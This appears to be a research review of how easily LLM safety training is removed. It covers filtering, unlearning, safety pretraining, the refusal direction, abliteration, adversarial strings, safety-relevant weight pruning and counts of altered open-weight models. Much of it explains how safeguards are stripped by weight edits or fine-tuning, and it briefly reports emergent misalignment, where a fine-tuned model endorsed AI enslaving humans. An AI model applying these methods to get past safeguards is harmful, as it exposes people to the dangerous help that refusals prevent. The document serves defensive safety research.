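Filtering can protect against attacks on inputs as well as tampering, but its effectiveness varies with the attack. On average, it did better than circuit breaking against an automated search for text that raises the score. Against prompts containing 16 worked examples, it did worse than circuit breaking but better than no defence. Tampering with the activations was surprisingly effective on filtered models when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that these attacks brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

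The importance of the failure against supplied text depends on what the model adds to that text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text can read it without a model's help. The danger then comes from what the model can explain or combine for a reader who could not manage alone, which multiple-choice questions do not measure. The weakness could even be useful for hosted models, because a developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

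### Missing facts and trained dispositions

Safety training that teaches refusal leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusals can use it. Data filtering removes that knowledge from the training data before the model learns it, which means an attacker has to supply it themselves.

An attacker can reverse a model's disposition to refuse without teaching it anything about the subject. Examples of compliance on a few topics can be enough, because the same disposition governs the model's replies on many others. Facts that were filtered out of the training data, however, have to be supplied more or less one by one, since an article about one pathogen contains little information about another. The tamper robustness of a filtered model therefore depends heavily on how hard the data is to obtain.

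Filtering can also improve generalization robustness, because no rewording of a question can extract a fact that the weights do not contain. This may be why it helped against some of the input attacks. It can provide both kinds of robustness for the same reason, but only against attackers who lack the facts. Attackers who have the facts can supply them through the prompt or through fine-tuning. Using the prompt is usually much easier, because it needs only the passage that answers the question.

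Many harms require no special knowledge. A model can write abuse, or try to comply with a harmful request, using ordinary language learned from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two instruction-tuned models of 1.7 billion parameters, released by another group. One had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning this filtered model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than fine-tuning the ordinary one. The filtered model was also substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful replies. Circuit breaking, by contrast, was effective on both models.

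Earlier researchers had seen similar results and suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, but not of precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Their two sets of experiments fit this hypothesis but do not establish it, because the models differed in size, training data and filtering method as well as in the kind of harm.

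### Identical behaviour, different knowledge

If the difference lies in what the weights contain, a model that only behaves as if it were ignorant should be easier to tamper with than one that really is. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this directly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the oracle on text in both languages. The measure of the remaining difference was the KL divergence,

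Σ p × log(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. The sum is zero when the models agree exactly, and training brought it close to zero.

When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the oracle learned it slowly. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle's outputs, learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division. SpecDef had already shown that models with the same outputs can differ in tamper robustness, but it needed artificial changes to the weight matrices, whereas ordinary training produced the difference here.

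Lee and colleagues used this as a defence. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the unwanted ability without removing it, and then distils the resulting model by training a new, randomly initialised model to copy its outputs. The new model learns the behaviour but not the hidden ability. With some unlearning methods, the new model relearned the ability nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

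Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the original to overwrite. Higher values of α made relearning slower and repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation, and the researchers needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

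The method did less well on a realistic task. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, it slowed relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining used. They measured tamper robustness throughout and did not test hostile prompts.

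### How long ignorance lasts

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that the advantage of filtering varies a lot. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed either medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Compared with RMU, an unlearning method, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document removal and 13 times as many after token removal for the largest models.

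Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering far less durable than O'Brien and colleagues had. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with about 1 billion weights, needed roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. That is about one three-thousandth of the text in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the two figures measure different things. A model may get better at predicting medical text by picking up vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues used.

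O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the final phase of training, hoping to make their filtered models harder to tamper with. This did not convincingly improve tamper resistance, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The scores may have risen because the false text still made the models more familiar with the field's concepts, in which case the increase reflects familiarity rather than knowledge.

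Glarou and Jaggi propose using some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step on medical text in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. With this addition, their largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, which had 113 million weights. The largest model also became somewhat worse at questions in biology, a neighbouring subject.

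These two studies suggest that removing documents is not always enough, and that developers can improve tamper robustness by filtering more finely or by suppressing what the filter misses. Filtering can also work on data other than text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at modelling them but not other proteins, and that the effect was greater in larger models.

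### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Filtering could make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about a subject if the model has to know the subject to recognise them. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both.

The result depended on the filtering method. After token removal, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

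Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a text is harmful. Consistent with this, they found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Removing a whole subject from training can therefore help refusals generalize across it, but may prevent a developer from allowing one part of the subject and forbidding another. The new questions were unfamiliar but not adversarial, so the experiment provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

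### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Since removing harmful text does not give a model a disposition to behave safely, some researchers have tried to teach that disposition during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained this way kept almost all their resistance to harmful requests after benign fine-tuning on mathematics problems, while models that had learned safe behaviour only in post-training lost much more. Because the fine-tuning was benign, this is evidence of tamper robustness only against accidental damage.

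In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when safety teaching should begin. They rewrote harmful text to explain why it was harmful, added dialogues in which a model refuses, and in some runs tagged dangerous passages. They introduced this material to models with 1.7 billion weights at the start of pretraining, 20% or 60% of the way through, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text.

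The base model that saw only safe text throughout training was the least safe, which supports the distinction between knowledge and disposition. Starting after 20% of training worked well in base models, after benign fine-tuning and against automated jailbreaks. The same training therefore improved both generalization robustness and resistance to accidental tampering. The researchers did not fine-tune the models on harmful examples.

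Other studies have mainly measured one property or the other. In *Beyond Safe Data*, adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant lowered it to 1.0%. The attacks used harmful prompts and did not change the model's weights. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' misalignment score, which measures how often they favour harmful behaviour, fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but did not disappear, so it survived at least one kind of non-adversarial further training.

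The test closest to deliberate tampering used abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) abliterated several safety-pretrained models, then gave each one 50 harmful requests. Models trained on safe text alone, or on safe text with rewritten harmful passages, lost many of their refusals, but a model whose training also included refusal dialogues and tags kept most of them.

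Agnihotri and colleagues infer that combining several kinds of safety material spreads refusal across more of the model's features, so removing one direction weakens refusal less. This is plausible, but they did not measure where refusal was located. The attack may also have been weak. It did not reduce refusals in Qwen3, but Russinovich later used abliteration to remove refusals from a model in that family. Even if the safeguards do resist abliteration, they may not survive adversarial fine-tuning, which has defeated other defences that held up against abliteration.

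## Studies of model internals: why wide coverage and easy removal can share a cause

Researchers who have traced refusal inside language models have found that a general representation of harm, probably formed in pretraining, feeds into refusal through a narrow step. This structure could make refusal both wide in coverage and easy to remove. However, hostile inputs can get past that step, and its narrowness explains only part of why safeguards are so easy to remove.

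### The common-cause argument

Let m(x) be how strongly a model's activations mark request x as harmful, and let k be the strength of the link from that representation to refusal. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

k × m(x) > t

where t is a threshold. Suppose that t is 2 and k is 1, and that a request for help with fraud has an m of 5 in English, 4 in Thai and 1 in a language the model handles badly. The model refuses in English and Thai but complies in the third language. If someone reduces k to 0.3, it complies in all three, because even the English request now reaches only 1.5.

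Coverage depends on m, which varies by request, while the effort of removal depends on k, which is the same for every request. The link corresponds to the common unit in the toy model. If pretraining produced m and safety training mostly set k, the breadth reading is right about m and the thin-change reading about k.

For this to be true of a real model, the representation of harm has to respond to requests unlike those in the safety training. Refusal also has to depend on that representation rather than on a simpler cue, such as particular English words. To show that the link is narrow, researchers need to end refusal by changing a small part of the model while leaving its other abilities intact. To show that different kinds of request share the link, they need to find it using one kind and check that removing it also ends refusal for the others. Observing activations alone is not enough,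 because a pattern can accompany refusal without causing it.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew precisely. They compiled some directly from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned each model on a related task and examined what happened to the original ability.

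The fine-tuned model typically computed g(f(x)), where f is the ability from pretraining and g is a small function learned in fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons could make the model use its original ability again, and a simple linear readout of the activations could still recover the original outputs. When the ability seemed to have vanished, a few steps of training on some of the pretraining data brought it back. Jain and colleagues also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories.

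This supports the idea of a thin change, but one of their tasks shows that reuse can also produce narrow coverage. If a model that can count the letter *a* in a string is fine-tuned to count the letter *b* on strings that always contain exactly two more *b*s than *a*s, it can get every training example right by counting the *a*s and adding two. A model that does this will answer six for a string with four *a*s and nine *b*s. Jain and colleagues call a pretrained ability strongly relevant if a wrapper around it gives correct answers on the whole task, and weakly relevant if it works only on the fine-tuning data. Safety training could go wrong in the same way, by linking refusal to something that merely tends to accompany harm in the training examples.

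None of these tasks involved refusing requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence on refusal in real models. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models already refuse many harmful requests, and that refusal directions from post-trained models also work in base models. This suggests that safety training strengthens an existing mechanism. But Joad and colleagues note that the mechanism is much weaker in base models.

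### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the link in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. This gave a candidate direction at each of many points in the network, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the smallest side effects.

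When they then erased the component of the activations along this direction, the models stopped refusing most of a separate set of 100 harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not just correlated with it.

Erasing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Among the largest models from the five families, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. A permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing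 for a model with 70 billion weights would cost less than $5, a direct measure of low tamper robustness.

The edit did not remove every refusal. With each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text), its attack success rate on HarmBench was 78% to 84% on three Qwen models but 4% to 23% on three Llama-2 models. Without the system prompt, the Llama-2 rates were 61% to 80%. Instructions in the input can apparently still produce refusals after the edit removes the direction, but anyone who has the weights can leave those instructions out.

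Arditi and colleagues caution that they do not know what the direction means. It could stand for refusal, harm or danger. The common-cause argument depends on the difference because it treats the representation of harm as separate from its link to refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later work that supports this separation. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different places in the prompt, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

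Kuo and colleagues saw something similar in a small Llama model after abliteration, which removes the refusal direction. Before the model began to reply, its activations for 100 harmful requests were still clearly distinct from those for 100 harmless ones. During the reply, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered moved towards those for harmless ones. In the formula, abliteration seems to reduce k while leaving m largely intact.

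### The weights that safety depends on

A single direction in the activations could still involve a large share of the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for refusal in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions.

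Removing the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusal, but it also lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Many of the weights that matter for refusal therefore also matter for general ability. The researchers instead tried removing only weights that scored high for safety but not for general ability. Removing less than 3% of the model's weights then raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing low-rank components of the weight matrices had similar results. In one case, the model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests and kept its 58% accuracy. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, cite later studies that put the share of safety-related parameters below 1%.

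The ability to recognise harm was much more widespread. More than half of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, carried enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the most informative heads ended refusal less efficiently than removing the isolated weights. This fits the common-cause argument quite well, since refusal depended on a small part of the network even though information about harm was available across it.

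Wei and colleagues then tested whether protecting that small part would preserve the safeguard. They fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions while freezing some of the weights that mattered most for safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
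| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all against fine-tuning on 100, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, the narrowness of the refusal mechanism explains why direct edits such as abliteration work, but not why fine-tuning does. The test counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it measures whether the model stops refusing rather than how good its answers are.

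To make the model comply with nearly all plain requests, the researchers had to remove up to 3% of its weights. Removing less than 1% was enough when they also used adversarial text or manipulated how the model chose its words. A small amount of tampering can therefore leave a model that still refuses ordinary requests but has lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks.

### One direction in fourteen languages

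Those experiments located a narrow step using mainly English requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on the same step in other languages. They translated the requests into 13 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba, giving 572 harmful test requests per language.

They first found the direction using only English requests, then erased it while the models answered in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language and in every model they tested, from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They then found directions using German, Chinese or Thai requests. In three models, erasing any one of these raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages where the model had refused reliably. Adding a direction reduced compliance, which fell to zero in most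 languages on Gemma 2.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to demonstrating the common-cause argument directly. The researchers used one language to find a step that refusals depended on, and they could then disable that step for the other languages, even those with different scripts and grammars. This would not have worked if the model had a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

Even so, the experiment leaves part of the argument untested. Wang and colleagues studied finished models and did not control which languages the developers had used in safety training. Their results show that the languages share a step, but not that safety training on English examples alone would have extended refusal to the others. A classifier judged whether the models complied after their answers were machine-translated into English, so the results also do not measure how useful the answers were.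 However, the researchers rejected directions that changed the model's first word too much, and the small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured suggest that the models stayed useful.

Harmful requests triggered the shared step less often in Yoruba than in English. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. Erasing the English direction raised the Yoruba figure to 87%, which removed about 70% of the Yoruba refusals. Most of those refusals therefore used the same step, although most harmful requests in Yoruba never triggered it.

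Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For each request, a is its average distance from requests of the same kind and b its average distance from requests of the other kind, and the score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A higher score means that the two groups are further apart. The table compares it with compliance before any intervention.

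| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

The explanation fits Gemma but not Llama, which separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German but complies with harmful requests more than twenty times as often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues say that harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group, which raises the separation score even though the group lies too close to the harmless one. Their intervention is better evidence. They calculated the average difference between the activations of harmful requests that the models answered and those that the models refused. Adding this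 difference to the activations of refused requests made the models answer 20% to 70% of those requests, and subtracting it from the activations of answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them. A request's position between the harmful and harmless groups therefore affects whether the model refuses it.

Liang and colleagues found less sharing between languages at the level of individual neurons. Amplifying the neurons most associated with safety in English reduced harmful replies in several other languages, but the sets of safety neurons overlapped much less for languages with little training data than for widely used ones. This is compatible with a shared refusal direction if the model detects harm using partly different neurons in different languages, and these neurons then feed into that direction. Wang and colleagues also regard the refusal direction as downstream of harm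 detection.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is further evidence that a small amount of training can act on something general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model supplying insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

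Because learning to write flawed code would not by itself change a model's opinions about humanity, the training probably altered something that affects many kinds of behaviour. Narrow safety training could have wide effects in the same way. The shared component is unlikely to be the refusal direction, though, because the fine-tuned model still refused explicit harmful requests far more often than a model trained to comply with them. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of a shared mechanism, but not the specific explanation based on refusal.

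### More than one direction

The strongest challenge to the single-direction account comes from studies of more varied refusals. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories, including requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer, and requests that require a body. They calculated a separate direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

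These directions are different but far from unrelated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. If 11 directions all have a similarity c with one another, their average has a similarity with each of them of

√((1 + 10c) / 11)

which is 0.74 when c is 0.5. So one averaged direction can capture a good deal of every category. In the experiments, erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into non-refusals, depending on the model.

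Directions from single categories mostly did much worse on the same test. The direction from general safety requests changed only 2% to 14% of refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own text, which reports that erasing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories refused. It also looks very different from the results of Arditi and colleagues. Joad and colleagues calculated each direction from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, which may have made the directions less reliable.

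The researchers looked for what the directions had in common using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features that are easier to interpret. They found that all the categories shared a core of features and that other features were specific to a topic or style. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, but in different words. Some directions produced warnings about harm, and others produced statements that the model has no body. The categories seem to differ more in how the model refuses than in whether it does.

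*Minionese* summarises another challenge to the claim that refusal has exactly one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal depends on cones, or families of directions, each of which can control it. A cone that spans a few dimensions is harder to remove than a single direction, but it is still a very small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. So these findings correct the claim without showing that refusal takes much effort to remove.

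Models that reason in text before they answer offer a different kind of redundancy. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful requests that they had refused. When the researchers pushed the activations towards compliance but kept the original written reasoning, the reasoning partly counteracted the push. To measure the influence of the text alone, they also gave unmodified models reasoning that had been written under the push. Both the activations and the reasoning contributed to refusal. However, the reasoning no longer counteracted the push when the model rewrote it under the altered activations. A model with edited weights would also write its reasoning under altered activations, so the reasoning may give little protection against tampering.

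Tampering attacks also appear to differ in how they work. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful instruction, producing the first words of a refusal and completing it. It compared fine-tuning on openly harmful examples with fine-tuning that gives the model a new identity, and concluded that the two attacks act through distinct mechanisms. The study covered only one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, but it suggests that defending one stage may not stop every attack.

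### How hostile inputs escape

The common-cause argument explains why refusal could cover unfamiliar inputs, but does not imply that refusal covers the worst ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studied this with artificial data that separated a task, such as "design", from its object, such as a bicycle or a bomb. It compared three forms of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, unlearning, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another.

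All three made minimal changes to the weights of the small networks inside the transformer. The changes moved unsafe inputs towards the null space of those weights, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. The activations of safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters. But the activations of hostile inputs were closer to the safe cluster, so the model processed those inputs as if they were safe. In this setting, a small change produced a general separation that an attacker could still get around.

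Arditi and colleagues observed a similar escape in a real model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They tested 128 harmful requests alone, with an adversarial string added, and with a random string of the same length added. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The adversarial string also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to this direction from the harmful instruction to the string itself, so they contributed much less.

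The adversarial text thus weakened the same direction that abliteration removes, but for only one request at a time. This evidence comes from only one adversarial string and one small model. Arditi and colleagues also point to earlier work in which adversarial text left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings could be true if such text keeps the model from refusing requests that it still represents as harmful.

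Some inputs weaken refusal even though nobody designed them to. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects activated the refusal direction less than open questions that the model refused. The evidence was clear in Llama-3.1-8B but only suggestive in Qwen3-8B. Erasing the direction reduced signs of refusal on the open questions but hardly changed the probability of choosing the right letter. Refusal and knowledge are therefore separate here, and a WMDP score may be a poor guide to whether a model would refuse the same questions in ordinary conversation.

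### What mechanism reuse explains

Reusing a pretrained mechanism can give safety training wide coverage but does not guarantee it. The counting model reused a pretrained ability and still failed as soon as a misleading regularity disappeared. Similarly, the shared refusal direction does little to produce a refusal when a Yoruba request does not activate it. Coverage depends on whether the pretrained representation is general and whether safety training connects refusal to that representation rather than to a cue.

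Reuse contributes more directly to easy removal, though not only in the way the common-cause argument proposes. If safety training leaves the abilities from pretraining almost unchanged, fine-tuning only has to make the model use its ability to comply again. This would be true even if refusal involved most of the network, and may explain why freezing two-thirds of the weights gave so little protection. A narrow link makes removal even easier, because someone can edit it directly without further training. But reuse does not require a narrow link, since safety training could in principle connect the same representation to refusal through many routes.

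A shared cause is therefore plausible for abliteration, since the same direction mediates refusal across languages and gives an attacker a single target. For fine-tuning, removal is more likely easy because safety training leaves the underlying abilities intact. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion but warn that their findings may not extend to larger or proprietary systems.

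### Spreading refusal over several mechanisms

In the toy model, separate routes to refusal made a safeguard harder to remove without narrowing its coverage. For the same to hold in a real model, the routes would have to be independent, and the evidence so far suggests that routes that look separate often share a component. Joad and colleagues found 11 directions for refusal, yet one mixture of them removed most refusals. They also cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses the features that normally produce refusal. Such backups could make a safeguard harder to remove, unless the same edit disables them too.

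Developers can also train a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed, as Kuo and colleagues did with ART. Fine-tuning is still harder to defend against, because it can change every route to refusal at once or create a way around them all. Spreading refusal across several routes is therefore more likely to help against direct edits and accidental damage than against adversarial fine-tuning, unless the developer also removes the abilities that refusal holds back.

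Researchers could test this directly by training several versions of one model on the same examples of refusal, varying the number of routes from harm to refusal. They would first need to confirm that the routes are independent by disabling them one at a time. They could then attack every version with jailbreaks, abliteration and adversarial fine-tuning. If the versions with more routes kept the same coverage and took more effort to fine-tune, narrowness would matter more than Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests.

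## What has happened to released models

Laboratory tests measure how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. The history of released models provides evidence about whether people make that effort, how soon after a release, and on what scale. It provides much less evidence about harm, because the available counts measure how many altered models people have published, regardless of how they are used. A model that helps a criminal counts the same as one that nobody runs or one that a novelist uses to write crime scenes.

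### Time, skill and shared copies

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of open-weight models. According to the Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests involving a chemical attack, card fraud and child sexual abuse. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss.

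Arditi and colleagues had already estimated that the computing for such an edit would cost less than $5 on a model with 70 billion weights. The newspaper's test suggests that the edit now takes less skill too, since the people who made it were not running a research laboratory.

Most users do not need even that much skill, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Tamper robustness describes only the cost to the first person who removes a safeguard. If the removal took $10,000 of work and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be one dollar per download. A defence that makes tampering moderately expensive may therefore protect less than that expense suggests, unless it deters everyone who would publish the altered model.

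Altered copies also appear sooner than they used to. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, measured the delay between a model's release and the first abliterated copy online. The average fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three days now, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*. In one case, an abliterated copy of an Alibaba model appeared within a day.

This delay is an imperfect measure of tamper robustness because it depends on how many people are waiting to alter a new model as well as on how hard the model is to alter. It could shrink even if safeguards had not become weaker.

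### Why the counts differ

Published counts of altered models range from about 3,500 to 29,000. The developer of one program for removing safeguards gave the lowest figure to the Financial Times. An NPR report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), counted abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, Transformer, 2026) gave a figure based on tags. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported a much higher figure from Tech Against Terrorism. The journal article *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) has the most detailed count.

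| Source | Date of count | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Language models on Hugging Face that matched any of a long list of search terms | 8,608 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one program, by its developer's own account | Over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | 2026 | Models on Hugging Face listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
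| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

The counts differ mainly because they include different things. NPR's count covers one technique, while Tech Against Terrorism's covers any model advertised as lacking safeguards. The search terms in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay", so its count could include models that nobody altered to stop them refusing.

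Many entries are also copies. A repository is a folder that usually holds one model, and people often upload the same altered model again in a different file format. In the 2025 study, more than half of the models were in a format designed for home computers, and a single account held 1,593 repositories. The total of 8,608 repositories therefore overstates how many times people removed safeguards.

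All the counts from Hugging Face depend on labels. They miss altered models that people keep private or publish under an ordinary name, and they include any model whose publisher falsely claims to have removed its safeguards.

The best evidence of growth is NPR's comparison with 2024, when Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models. The number has since risen tenfold, but this probably overstates the growth in altered models as a whole, because abliteration was new in 2024 and some people may have switched to it from fine-tuning. The 8,608 repositories found in September 2025 and the 29,000 found a year later are an even less reliable comparison, because the two searches used different methods.

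Download figures have similar problems. The program's developer told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads across its collection, but had no figures for 837 of the repositories. Downloads can outnumber users, because someone who runs a model on a new device or a rented server may have to download it again. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

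Twenty accounts supplied 86% of the downloads, so relatively few people can supply altered models to many others. But the models in the study made up fewer than one in 200 of those on Hugging Face.

### How the altered models behave

To check whether the alterations had worked as labeled, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the altered models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

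The study counted partial answers as compliance, and some of its requests concerned stereotypes, misinformation or breaches of European and Chinese rules, so these percentages are not rates of dangerous help. The unmodified models also did not include the original of every one of the 20 altered models, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models other than the alterations.

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published results from a test comparing altered models with their originals on more than 200 requests, each written in three versions. The user openly declared a terrorist purpose, presented the request as a covert operation, or claimed to be a safety researcher. The score, out of 100, measures how consistently a model refuses, and gives more weight to more serious subjects.

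CBS News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. All 13 altered models in the test failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026).

The Llama result comes close to a real example of safety training that is both broad and easy to remove. The original model refused nearly all the requests, across many subjects and three stated purposes, and the abliterated copy refused almost none. But the test used fairly plain requests, so a score of 97 measures average behaviour, not resistance to a determined attacker. A model could pass only if it gave no complete answers about mass-casualty subjects, and only two of the 134 ranked models passed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that both were Anthropic's.

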